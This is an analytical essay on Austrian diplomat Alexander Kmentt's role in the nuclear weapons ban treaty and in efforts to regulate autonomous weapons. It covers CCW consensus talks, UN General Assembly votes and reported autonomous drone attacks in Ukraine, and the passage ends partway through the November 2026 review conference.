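# Alexander Kmentt on nuclear ban diplomacy as a model for regulating autonomous weapons

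## Kmentt's two campaigns

Alexander Kmentt is an Austrian diplomat who has worked on two campaigns to change the law on weapons. The first led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), or nuclear ban treaty, which 122 states adopted in 2017 although the nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations. The second is for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. No such treaty exists yet, and it is uncertain whether the method that produced the nuclear ban can produce one.

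Kmentt has said little explicitly about nuclear ban diplomacy as a model for regulating autonomous weapons. At a conference on autonomous weapons that Austria held in Vienna in April 2024, many speakers compared them to nuclear weapons by calling the present an "Oppenheimer moment". In *At the Crossroads*, a report on the conference, Weiss asked Kmentt to explain the comparison. He replied that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki many people, including the physicists J. Robert Oppenheimer and Albert Einstein, warned about nuclear weapons and pushed for regulation. He said that leading AI experts are now doing the same, and that the geopolitical situation makes it very hard to agree on rules. In *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Kmentt (2025) added that Cold War politics overshadowed the scientists' warnings, that a long arms race followed, and that rivalry between states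 is again an obstacle to regulation.

In both places the comparison is with the failure to control nuclear weapons after 1945, not with the success of 2017. Weiss gave Kmentt a chance to mention that success by bringing up his part in the nuclear ban treaty and asking whether a treaty on autonomous weapons was on its way. Kmentt answered that the challenge was to get from years of discussion to negotiation, and did not mention the nuclear treaty.

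Others have drawn lessons from the nuclear ban more freely than Kmentt has. Mines Action Canada, a disarmament group, identified several for anyone seeking a ban on autonomous weapons, the first being that weapons are much easier to prohibit before anyone uses them. Human Rights Watch (2022) cited the nuclear ban treaty, along with the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, as examples for states that wanted to leave a stalled forum and negotiate elsewhere. Kmentt has contributed mostly through his practical work, which began well before either campaign.

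### A career in disarmament

From 2000 to 2004 Kmentt was Austria's deputy representative to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the UN body for negotiating arms treaties. The conference decides by consensus, and Gibbons (2021), in *Reviving Hopes for Nuclear Disarmament*, notes that it has made no progress on any new agreement since 1996. Kmentt then headed the foreign ministry's nuclear unit, spent five years at the organisation that prepares for the nuclear test ban treaty, and became director of the ministry's disarmament department in 2011, according to the official biography in UN Geneva's *New Permanent Representative of Austria Presents Credentials to the Director-General* (2025).

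Kmentt made his name in that post. According to the European Leadership Network's *Alexander Kmentt*, he organised the December 2014 Vienna conference on what nuclear weapons do to people and drew up the pledge that Austria issued there, which 135 states came to support. From 2016 to 2019 he was Austria's representative on the European Union's Political and Security Committee in Brussels. He helped design the process that led to the nuclear ban treaty, but he officially held the Brussels job when states negotiated the text in 2017, which has some bearing on how much of the treaty can be credited to him.

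Kmentt wrote a book about the treaty during a sabbatical at King's College London, then returned to the disarmament department in 2021. He presided over the first meeting of the treaty's member states in June 2022. By then he was also working on autonomous weapons. His ministry organised the 2024 Vienna conference, and the programme in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists him as co-moderator of a panel. In December 2025 he became Austria's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, where the main talks on autonomous weapons take place. Kmentt (2026), in *Statement to the Conference on Disarmament*, addressed the body where he had served 26 years earlier "as a much younger diplomat".

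### From broken promises to a ban

The nuclear campaign grew out of disappointment with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbids nuclear weapons to all its members except China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In return, Article VI commits every member to pursue effective measures towards disarmament. Many of the states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons never expected the five to keep theirs permanently.

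In 2000 the members agreed on 13 "practical steps" towards disarmament, but the consensus behind them broke down during George W. Bush's presidency. In 2010, encouraged by Barack Obama's promise to work for a world without nuclear weapons, they agreed on a 64-item action plan. That plan also went largely unfulfilled, while Obama planned a costly modernisation of the American arsenal. Gibbons quotes Kmentt as saying that the fading of Obama's vision helped push states and campaigners towards a different process, with a goal they could reach even if the nuclear-armed states stayed away.

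The 2010 conference did leave something to build on. *The back story of the ban treaty* (2022), from International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), recounts that the final document, at the urging of the International Committee of the Red Cross, expressed concern about the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons. Some diplomats who had worked on the landmine and cluster munition treaties had already been wondering how to apply the humanitarian approach of those treaties to nuclear weapons. Their efforts and those of campaigners became the Humanitarian Initiative, a drive to debate nuclear weapons in terms of their effects on people.

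Norway gave the initiative its practical start by funding campaign groups in the early 2010s and hosting a first conference in Oslo in March 2013, to which 127 states sent delegations. The five nuclear-weapon states refused to come, explaining in a joint statement that the meeting would distract from their own approach to disarmament. The statement persuaded few of the people it was aimed at because that approach had a poor record since 2000. *The Treaty Prohibiting Nuclear Weapons* (2021), from the Vienna disarmament research centre VCDNP, summarises the launch of Kmentt's book, where he argued that this early refusal to talk gave the movement energy. Two more conferences followed in 2014, in Nayarit, Mexico, and in Vienna, each larger than the last. By 2015, 159 states supported the initiative's joint statement.

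According to IPPNW's review, many of these governments were slow to embrace a ban, although the campaigners needed their votes. The nuclear-armed states, the review adds, assumed from the beginning that a ban treaty was the aim, and the campaigners knew that this was correct. The decisive steps took place at the United Nations. A working group discussed options in 2013, and a second recommended in 2016 that the General Assembly open negotiations on a prohibition. States began and finished those negotiations in 2017. The treaty, agreed in July of that year, seven years after the sentence of 2010, forbids its members to make, test, station or use nuclear weapons, or to threaten their use. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, after 50 ratifications.

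### The 2021 book

Kmentt (2021) gives an insider's account of this story in *The Treaty Prohibiting Nuclear Weapons*. At the launch, he said that earlier accounts had underplayed the role of states and that he wanted to give the diplomat's side. He uses internal strategy documents and messages in his possession to reconstruct the tactical choices of a small group of governments. An outsider could not have written the book, but it calls for some caution because Kmentt is one of the people whose decisions these papers record.

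The concept that holds the book together is human security, which Gibbons explains as security centred on people: individuals have their needs met and communities are safe. Kmentt sets it against the view that security belongs to states and that nuclear weapons provide it. One chapter then answers the treaty's critics. A policy brief that previewed the argument, Kmentt (2021), in *The Humanitarian Initiative and the TPNW*, goes through the objections:

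- Some critics say the ban undermines the NPT. Kmentt replies that it carries out Article VI, and that its leading supporters have kept their NPT promises better than its accusers have. South Africa, for one, dismantled its own nuclear weapons.
- Others find fault with the treaty's rules on inspections. Kmentt points out that each member must keep at least the inspection arrangements it already has, and that a nuclear-armed state which joins must accept adequate ones, which the NPT does not require of the five.
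- To the charge that the treaty divides states, he answers that the nuclear powers dislike it for being divisive, and that it is divisive only because they dislike it.
- To those who want to wait for a safer world, he says that some imbalance between states will always exist and will always supply an excuse.

Kmentt's answer on division is neat, but he accepts that the treaty split the NPT's members and disputes only whose fault that was. His answer on waiting is stronger, and he later applied the same logic to autonomous weapons. In 2021 he called it "disingenuous" to make a better security environment a precondition for nuclear disarmament. In his 2025 article he used the same word for states that want universal agreement before they regulate autonomous weapons, though he doesn't mention the parallel.

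Reviewers liked the book. Gibbons, a political scientist, recommended it to both supporters and opponents of the treaty and singled out the chapter on the critics. IPPNW's reviewer called Kmentt's perspective indispensable. Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, described the book at its launch as a primer on diplomacy and praised its sourcing. IPPNW and Kane were hardly neutral, since IPPNW founded the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which won the Nobel Peace Prize for its work towards the treaty, and Kane also wrote one of the book's jacket endorsements. Neither Gibbons's review nor IPPNW's compares Kmentt's account with one from the governments that fought the treaty.

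The book appears not to discuss autonomous weapons. None of its eight chapters is about them, the two annexes contain Austria's pledge and the text of the treaty, and neither the reviews nor the summary of the book's launch mentions the subject. The book is an account of one treaty, from which a reader can extract a method, but it leaves open whether that method would work for a different weapon. Kmentt did mean the book to be instructive. In his *Introduction* he recommends it to anyone interested in "diplomatic tradecraft", as the story of a policy pursued successfully against the most powerful military states.

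### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

In 2025 Kmentt wrote that states still had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. His working definition depends on what the weapon does after someone activates it. A drone is autonomous in this sense if it carries a description of a type of target, searches an area with its sensors and strikes whatever matches. The person who launched it does not know exactly what it will hit, or where, or when. A drone is not autonomous if a remote operator watches its camera feed, picks a target and fires. An autonomous weapon may use AI, but the definition does not require it.

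Autonomous weapons reached the UN's agenda in 2013, when Christof Heyns, its special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reported on them to the Human Rights Council. States began discussing them in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. In 2016 the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met since 2017. The group can discuss the issue and recommend action but cannot make law.

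The expert group's main early result was a set of 11 guiding principles in 2019. They affirm that international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought, applies in full to autonomous weapons, and that humans remain responsible for their use. Anja Dahlmann, a German arms control researcher, said at a seminar reported in VCDNP's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2024) that the group had made little progress towards binding rules since then. The CCW's review conference of December 2021 could have gone further but ended without agreement, notably after opposition from Russia and the United States, according to Amnesty International UK's *Geneva*. Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots*, adds Britain, India and Israel to the list of opponents. By then the talks had lasted longer than it took to get from the NPT conference of 2010 to the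 text of the nuclear ban treaty. In 2023 the members extended the expert group's mandate to 2026 and asked it for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty or a political declaration.

The talks move at this pace because the CCW works by consensus. Any one state can block a decision, whether on the group's reports and mandates or on new law. An objector rarely needs to use this veto openly, because the other states weaken the text beforehand to avoid it. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* gives the example of the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons, which protects civilian areas from firebombing but does not prohibit burning soldiers alive. Kmentt reports that Russia has used procedure to delay the talks on autonomous weapons and to keep expressions of urgency out of the group's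 reports. He also writes that a few of the states that promoted the CCW as the forum in 2016 did so knowing they could exploit its working method.

In a passage from his 2021 book that IPPNW's review quotes, Kmentt explains why the nuclear negotiators preferred the rules of the General Assembly, where states can vote. He argues that the possibility of a vote gives everyone a reason to look for a compromise, whereas strict consensus creates a "veto-mindset" and so makes consensus less likely. Four years later, he complains of the same mechanism in the CCW.

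States that defend the CCW answer that rules on autonomous weapons will work only if the militarily significant powers take part, and that consensus keeps those powers in the talks. They can cite the expert group's last session, in September 2026, when all 128 states agreed on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons and their use, as the Italian Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported. But consensus required a final report that Human Rights Watch, in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), judged "significantly watered down", at a time when a record number of states wanted to negotiate binding rules. Two months later, the CCW's members agreed to begin drafting an instrument but could not agree to negotiate a legally binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026).

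## The humanitarian argument, from nuclear to autonomous weapons

For most of the nuclear age, governments discussed nuclear weapons in terms of deterrence, the theory that a state will not attack an enemy able to destroy it in return. Nuclear-armed states, their allies and their strategic experts dominated the debate. As late as 2016, according to Mines Action Canada, the British ambassador told a UN committee that the states pressing for a ban, unlike those opposing it, had no security concerns. The Humanitarian Initiative gave the states seeking a ban a way to answer by focusing on what nuclear weapons do to people.

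### How the nuclear argument works

The humanitarian argument begins with the effects of a single nuclear explosion. Doctors and relief workers have described the damage from blast, heat and radiation since Hiroshima and Nagasaki were destroyed in 1945. The chair of the 2013 Oslo conference concluded that probably no state or international body could cope with the immediate emergency after a detonation. The argument also relies on evidence of how easily a detonation might happen, including through a mistaken launch, which deterrence does not prevent. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false.

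The next step in the argument is that the effects of nuclear war cross borders. Fallout drifts, and smoke from burning cities could cool the climate and ruin harvests on other continents, so a country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed enemy can still suffer. According to Mines Action Canada, this point gave every state a stake in the 2017 negotiations. If every state bears the risk, every state may speak about it, and expertise in deterrence gives nobody the right to decide for the rest.

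In *The Humanitarian Case for Banning Nuclear Weapons* (Giacomo, 2022), an interview conducted shortly before the first meeting of the treaty's members, Kmentt described the evidence on humanitarian consequences and risks as the treaty's rationale. He said it was fair and legitimate to discuss the weapons in this way "because the risks are borne by the entire international community", and that most states without nuclear weapons had felt "disenfranchised" for decades. He also pointed to people already harmed by the nuclear powers' tests in Kazakhstan, Algeria and the Pacific islands. The Soviet Union exploded more than 450 bombs at one site in Kazakhstan alone. The treaty obliges its members to help such victims, an idea that Kmentt said drew on the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions.

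Kmentt concluded from the consequences and risks of nuclear weapons that relying on them is irresponsible and unsustainable, "so nobody should have them". This is the most disputable step in his argument, because a believer in deterrence can accept every fact about a detonation and reply that those facts are what keep the peace. Kmentt answered that Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine had exposed how precarious that peace is. The evidence strongly supports the view that all states deserve a say, but it gives weaker support to the view that deterrence is a mistake, because that depends on how likely deterrence is to fail, which nobody can measure.

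### Kmentt's case on autonomous weapons

Kmentt made his fullest case on autonomous weapons in his 2025 article. He starts from international humanitarian law, which was written for human beings. It requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and take precautions. Kmentt argues that people cannot exercise the control this requires over a weapon whose behaviour they cannot understand or predict, and that without such control it is unclear who is accountable for an unlawful killing.

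Kmentt uses the Martens clause to raise concerns beyond these legal problems. The clause, named after the Russian delegate Fyodor Martens, first appeared in the preamble to the 1899 Hague Convention on land warfare. It provides that where no treaty covers a situation, people are still protected by established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Kmentt takes from it the broader idea that the law of war should respond to what society finds acceptable, which lets him put ethics, human rights and security on the agenda. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can make a weapon unlawful by itself or only guides the reading of other rules. Kmentt does not take a side or claim that the clause already forbids autonomous weapons.

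Kmentt's main ethical objection is to machines that target people. He writes that targeting people this way risks depriving them of their dignity and dehumanising the use of force. The objection would hold even if the machine made no mistakes and killed only soldiers whom a human could lawfully have shot. But Kmentt also expects mistakes, since a system that sorts people into demographic groups may reproduce the prejudices in its data, and the errors would fall most heavily on marginalised communities. He also worries that protections for wounded soldiers will disappear if they get in the way of automation.

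Human rights law matters because Kmentt expects police and border guards, as well as armies, to use these weapons. Outside war, the right to life generally allows police to kill only as a last resort, so a rule strict enough for combat may allow them far too much force.

The remaining arguments are about security. A government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may use force more readily, and machines that react to one another at high speed may escalate a clash before any human can intervene. Once the weapons are cheap, armed groups and terrorists may adopt them. Kmentt told a regional security meeting in April 2026 that the risk of the weapons spreading to non-state actors was perhaps unprecedented (*Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, 2026). He said the biggest threat was a "race to the bottom", in which rivalry erodes existing law.

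### What carries over from one case to the other

The clearest match with his nuclear argument is in the same speech. Kmentt said that only a few countries are developing autonomous weapons but all will face the consequences, so all should take part in considering the risks and the solutions. He made the same argument about nuclear weapons in 2022. The vocabulary is also similar. He said that Austria's resolutions in the UN General Assembly "democratize" the discussion, and Mines Action Canada quotes Costa Rica's remark about the Humanitarian Initiative that "democracy has come to nuclear disarmament". Kmentt did not draw the parallel himself, and he mentioned weapons of mass destruction in the speech only to point out that autonomous weapons do not belong among them.

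He made that remark to explain why the consequences will spread, but the two arguments differ on this point. Radioactive fallout reaches a country without its consent, whereas autonomous weapons will arrive because manufacturers sell them cheaply, and some of the buyers will be governments that Kmentt wants to bring into the debate. A government may fear what its neighbour or a rebel army will buy and still want the weapons for itself. Sharing the risk gives such a government good reason to attend the talks, but less reason to support a strict rule than fallout gave to states that had already renounced nuclear weapons.

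On nuclear weapons, Kmentt and his allies shifted the discussion from security to human suffering. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have been about humanitarian law from the start, and Kmentt complains that this is too narrow. He wants to add peace and security, which the nuclear powers once used to keep others out of the discussion. In both cases, he objects to a small group of states deciding which concerns are relevant.

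### The "Oppenheimer moment"

Alexander Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister, used the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" at the 2024 Vienna conference. In his 2025 article, Kmentt attributes the phrase to others and agrees that there are parallels. He names only two, the scientists' unheeded warnings and the arms race that followed. He does not claim that autonomous weapons are as destructive as nuclear weapons.

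Mines Action Canada draws a similar lesson, that diplomats should listen to scientists, and notes that thousands of AI experts and roboticists have called for a ban. It also mentions that the UN's first resolution, in 1946, supported nuclear disarmament. Governments had therefore heard the warning early and endorsed it on paper, but they failed to reach an agreement. That makes the history a closer fit for the talks in Geneva, where delegates have listened to experts for over a decade, and it limits what more expert warnings can achieve.

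### Harm on record and harm to come

The nuclear campaign could point to two destroyed cities, survivors and the victims of nuclear tests. Kmentt's argument for regulating autonomous weapons rests mostly on who decides to kill and on harm that may follow. His 2025 article mentions early examples in Ukraine and Gaza but doesn't describe any deaths. Since then, reports of two attacks in Ukraine have begun to provide specific cases of harm, though the evidence for each has gaps.

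The earlier attack reportedly took place around mid-2024 near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) made it public in June 2026, based on a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. According to his account in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), ten quadcopters flew to the front in what he called "Terminator mode", with no video feed and no link to an operator, to attack anything they found. Piloted drones later inspected the area, and the Ukrainians concluded from this that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

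Nobody watched the drones strike, so even Kokhanovskyy could only infer that they killed people. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and probably won't, because Ukraine officially does not field such weapons. Kokhanovskyy was describing something his country's rules forbid, which is some reason to believe him. But drone makers benefit from a reputation for advanced technology, and officials at the same press event indicated that the government was talking with companies about whether to relax the rules.

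There is more physical evidence for the second attack. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones struck a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts believe the drones were fully autonomous. They had cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six transmitted no radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside, with stored images of the terrain for navigation and code that, they said, showed which kinds of target the drones had been trained to recognise. They believe an operator sends the drone to a place such as a petrol station, where it picks a target such as a propane tank.

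The deaths are not in doubt, but the finding that the drone was autonomous depends on investigators from one side of the war. Reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones from the attack, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, writes that this drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. If so, they died because a drone searching for fuel tanks crashed, and the software did not select them as targets.

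Neither report firmly establishes that a machine chose a person as its target. This may be why UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Red Cross committee president Mirjana Spoljaric chose cautious words on 25 August, a day after the newspaper's investigation appeared. The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports their warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". The line they meant was the autonomous targeting of humans, and they did not say that anyone had crossed it.

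The Zaporizhzhia attack does illustrate Kmentt's worry about accountability. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators selected a category of target rather than a particular victim, while international criminal law requires a person who intended a particular crime. Some lawyers reply that whoever launches a weapon remains responsible for it. That reply is persuasive here because, according to the Ukrainian account, a person programmed an armed drone to fly to a petrol station in a city. Responsibility would be much harder to assign if the drone had searched a wide area and found the petrol station by itself.

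The greater difficulty for a campaign built on humanitarian evidence is that victims cannot tell whether a weapon was autonomous. Survivors of Hiroshima could testify to effects specific to nuclear weapons, but the people at the petrol station would have suffered the same explosion if a pilot had steered the drone. Investigators must use wreckage and code to prove that no pilot did, and those in Zaporizhzhia had intact drones to examine only because some failed to explode. According to Small Wars Journal, weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations easier to deny. Further attacks will therefore add victims but may not produce the kind of record that the nuclear campaign had.

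### Is it too late to ban them first?

Mines Action Canada counted 71 years, 11 months and one day between the bombing of Hiroshima and the adoption of the nuclear ban. In that time, the world's stockpile rose above 60,000 warheads before falling to about 15,000. The group concluded that states should have banned nuclear weapons in 1945 and should now ban autonomous weapons before their first use.

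If the reports from Ukraine are right, that chance has gone. But first use was probably never the real obstacle, since states banned landmines and cluster munitions after armies had used both for decades. Nuclear weapons were harder to ban because the most powerful states had built their defence around them. The prospects for regulating autonomous weapons therefore depend on how heavily armies rely on them, and the evidence so far suggests that armies are still experimenting. Meduza reports that both sides in Ukraine have used machine vision on a large scale only to stay locked on a target that an operator has already chosen. Kmentt's own version of the argument still applies, though with less time left to act on it, because he warned about the period before the weapons become widespread, not before their first use.

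### Whether alarm about "killer robots" has backfired

Some scholars think campaigners have relied too heavily on fear. In *When stigmatization does not work*, Solovyeva and Hynek (2023) studied the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of almost 200 organisations that has sought a ban since 2013. The campaign won over many governments, thousands of experts and more than 20 Nobel peace laureates, but it had produced no treaty after ten years. Solovyeva and Hynek call this "over-securitization", meaning that the campaign widened its support and deepened the sense of danger without achieving a legal rule.

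Their explanation is that autonomous weapons are much harder to define than landmines. Autonomy is a matter of degree, and many existing missiles and air defences already have some of it. The campaign simplified the subject to create urgency, and the public came to picture these weapons through the Terminator films, which made it easy for opponents to dismiss the whole idea as science fiction. Solovyeva and Hynek do not oppose a ban, but they ask whether a more technical debate among experts, aimed at the minimum everyone can accept, would work better.

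The Zaporizhzhia case illustrates their point about definitions. They count only weapons that can select a human target, so a drone that looks for propane tanks might fall outside their category, though it fits the definition Kmentt uses. They acknowledge that the campaign's definition has become more realistic, and their criticism applies less to Kmentt, whose argument rests on control and legal responsibility. Opponents also cannot blame the film imagery on campaigners alone, since a drone maker calls a setting on his product "Terminator mode".

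The best reply is that support for a treaty should be weak if alarm had discredited the idea. Yet Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 governments in favour during the CCW's review conference in November 2026. Opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia weakened the outcome, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The alternative that Solovyeva and Hynek suggest is close to what the CCW's expert group already does, and that has not produced a binding rule either. They may be right that vague definitions give reluctant states an excuse. But the nuclear campaign did not persuade nuclear-armed states either, and it got its treaty because the other states could vote to go ahead without them.

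## Building a coalition and choosing a forum

The states that wanted a nuclear ban could go ahead without the nuclear powers only if they had enough other governments on their side and a forum where a majority could decide. They spent about six years winning over those governments, and the treaty was finished less than a year after the UN decided to negotiate it.

### How the nuclear coalition worked

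Kmentt was one of the diplomats in the small core group of governments that planned the campaign. By 2016 Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa were leading the work at the UN. None of the six had nuclear weapons or relied on an ally's, so they could support a ban without changing their own defence policy.

The core group depended on campaigners to reach other governments. Gibbons reports that Kmentt calls Norway's funding of them the "operational launch" of the Humanitarian Initiative. The funding brought in people with experience of earlier humanitarian treaties. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) lobbied governments to attend the conferences and UN working groups. It also held regional meetings for states that seldom paid attention to nuclear policy. These meetings mattered because a country with no nuclear specialists has the same vote in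 the General Assembly as France. But governments wrote the treaty, and they left out some of what ICAN had asked for.

Norway, the coalition's first sponsor, stopped promoting the initiative after a change of government in 2013, and in 2016 it joined most of its NATO allies in voting against negotiations. The coalition continued without Norway because Mexico and Austria had by then taken over the conferences.

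The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gave the coalition legal authority. States have given it a formal role under the Geneva Conventions, so when it applied humanitarian law to nuclear weapons, governments could not easily dismiss its arguments as activism.

Austria's pledge from the 2014 Vienna conference let the coalition count its members. Speaking only for itself, Austria promised to work to "fill the legal gap" on prohibiting and eliminating nuclear weapons. It then invited other states to endorse the text, which became the Humanitarian Pledge. Because Austria had not negotiated the text with anyone, no opponent could weaken it. Campaigners usually counted 127 formal endorsements, while the European Leadership Network's biography of Kmentt gives 135 supporters. Either figure is well over half of the UN's 193 members.

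The coalition used these numbers in the General Assembly. All members debate disarmament in its First Committee, which sends draft resolutions to the plenary, the formal meeting of the whole Assembly. In October 2016 the First Committee voted to open negotiations on a nuclear ban by 123 to 38, with 16 abstentions, and the plenary confirmed this in December by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against the negotiations but could not stop them. The negotiating conference could also decide by vote, so the treaty passed despite opposition from the Netherlands, by 122 votes to 1, with Singapore abstaining.

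### A similar coalition for autonomous weapons

Austria has used many of the same elements in the autonomous weapons effort as in the nuclear one, though Kmentt has not described it as a copy. In 2022, 70 states supported a joint statement on autonomous weapons. A year later, Austria introduced the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject with ten partners, whom Kmentt listed in his April 2026 speech: Belgium, Brazil, Costa Rica, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka and Switzerland.

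Brazil, Ireland and Mexico had also helped lead the nuclear campaign. Belgium, a NATO member, voted against the nuclear negotiations in 2016, so its presence shows that this coalition can recruit governments that the nuclear one could not.

Costa Rica, the Philippines, Trinidad and Tobago, and Sierra Leone hosted regional conferences, which Kmentt credits with consolidating support for regulation. These conferences served much the same purpose as ICAN's regional meetings, except that governments hosted them. The ICRC has again supplied legal arguments. Its *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* urged states to use the CCW's 2026 review conference to launch negotiations on a new protocol.

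Stop Killer Robots lobbies governments and tracks their positions, as ICAN did. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the expert group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, including 66 CCW members, just over half of the membership. The original 42 included countries with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons, as Stop Killer Robots pointed out, as well as countries likely to suffer from them.

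The Global South, which supplied most of the votes for the nuclear ban, is less united on autonomous weapons. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of developing countries, has called for a legally binding instrument, and Brazil, Mexico and Pakistan have pushed hard for negotiations. But India, a founding member of the bloc, voted against the first resolution in 2023. Heute's *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot* (2026) lists India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the four states blocking binding rules. Many other developing countries are absent from the CCW talks in Geneva. Kmentt told his Southeast Asian audience in April 2026 that CCW membership was particularly low in their region.

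### The 2024 Vienna conference

*Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation* (Klare, 2024) reports that Austria's April 2024 conference on autonomous weapons drew more than 1,000 participants, including officials from 144 states. Austria's 2014 Vienna conference on nuclear weapons had drawn 158 states. In his closing summary of the 2024 conference, Foreign Minister Schallenberg reported a "strong convergence" on the two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully or that are ethically unacceptable, and regulate all others.

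Participants agreed much less about where to negotiate. Austria, Brazil, Egypt, Germany, Mexico, Pakistan and South Africa were among those that supported negotiating a treaty, and most participants seemed to want the negotiations held outside the CCW. Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States still thought the CCW was the best place for discussion. Some of these states also preferred voluntary limits, which the United States had set out in a political declaration the year before.

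As in 2014, Austria invited other governments to endorse a document it had written. By early 2025, 40 had endorsed the chair's summary, fewer than a third of the number that joined the Humanitarian Pledge. The comparison is a little unfair because the pledge had longer to gather support, but it suggests that many governments will attend a conference on autonomous weapons without wanting to commit themselves afterwards.

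### What the General Assembly votes were for

The Assembly has backed action on autonomous weapons by larger margins than it ever backed the nuclear ban. The figures below show votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | Plenary | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Secretary-General to collect states' views |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Informal talks in New York |
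| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Expert group to finish its elements of an instrument |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | Usually votes in December | CCW to advance to negotiations |

Kmentt's 2025 article gives 164 as the number of states behind the 2023 resolution, but this is the First Committee figure reported in *Large majority against killer robots* (2023). The plenary figure was 152, according to Podar's *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* (2024).

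Vote totals often differ between the committee and the plenary more because of attendance than persuasion. In 2024, the resolution received 161 yes votes in the committee (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024) and 166 in the plenary (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2024). Podar attributes the increase to yes votes from Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. In 2025, the total rose from 156 in the committee (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025) to 164 in the plenary (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

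The United States' position changed more than the totals did. It voted for the resolution in the First Committee in 2023. On 29 October 2026 it voted against, together with Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

Unlike the nuclear resolution of 2016, none of these resolutions opened treaty negotiations. States have used them to gather views, hold informal talks and urge the CCW to act. A government that wants to keep the issue in the CCW can vote for all of that, which helps explain the large majorities.

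In April 2026 Kmentt said the resolutions served to widen the debate and to set "clear expectations" for the expert group. He did not present the Assembly as a replacement for the group. In 2025 he had written that the group's immediate priority was to finish its work and recommend negotiations on a legally binding instrument, preferably a year early. The following spring he still hoped that the group's text would be the basis for negotiations and that the review conference would decide on them.

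He held to this course despite his doubts about the CCW. His 2025 article questions whether it was wise to send the issue there in 2016, but says there was "not yet a sufficient partnership" for taking it elsewhere. Trying the CCW first also had a tactical advantage, because hesitant governments would have less reason to ask for more time there if a serious attempt had failed.

### The review conference of November 2026

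The CCW's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what should follow the expert group's mandate, working from the group's September report. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that the group had agreed that forces should limit the types of target, duration and area of an attack, that they should be able to deactivate the weapon where feasible, and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. The ICRC objected that the group had only restated general principles without settling what to prohibit. It wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably.

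Governments arrived with incompatible plans. The United States proposed drafting a non-binding document by the end of 2029. It argued that states could revise such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratifications, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a compromise of 15 days of negotiations a year and a draft protocol by 2028.

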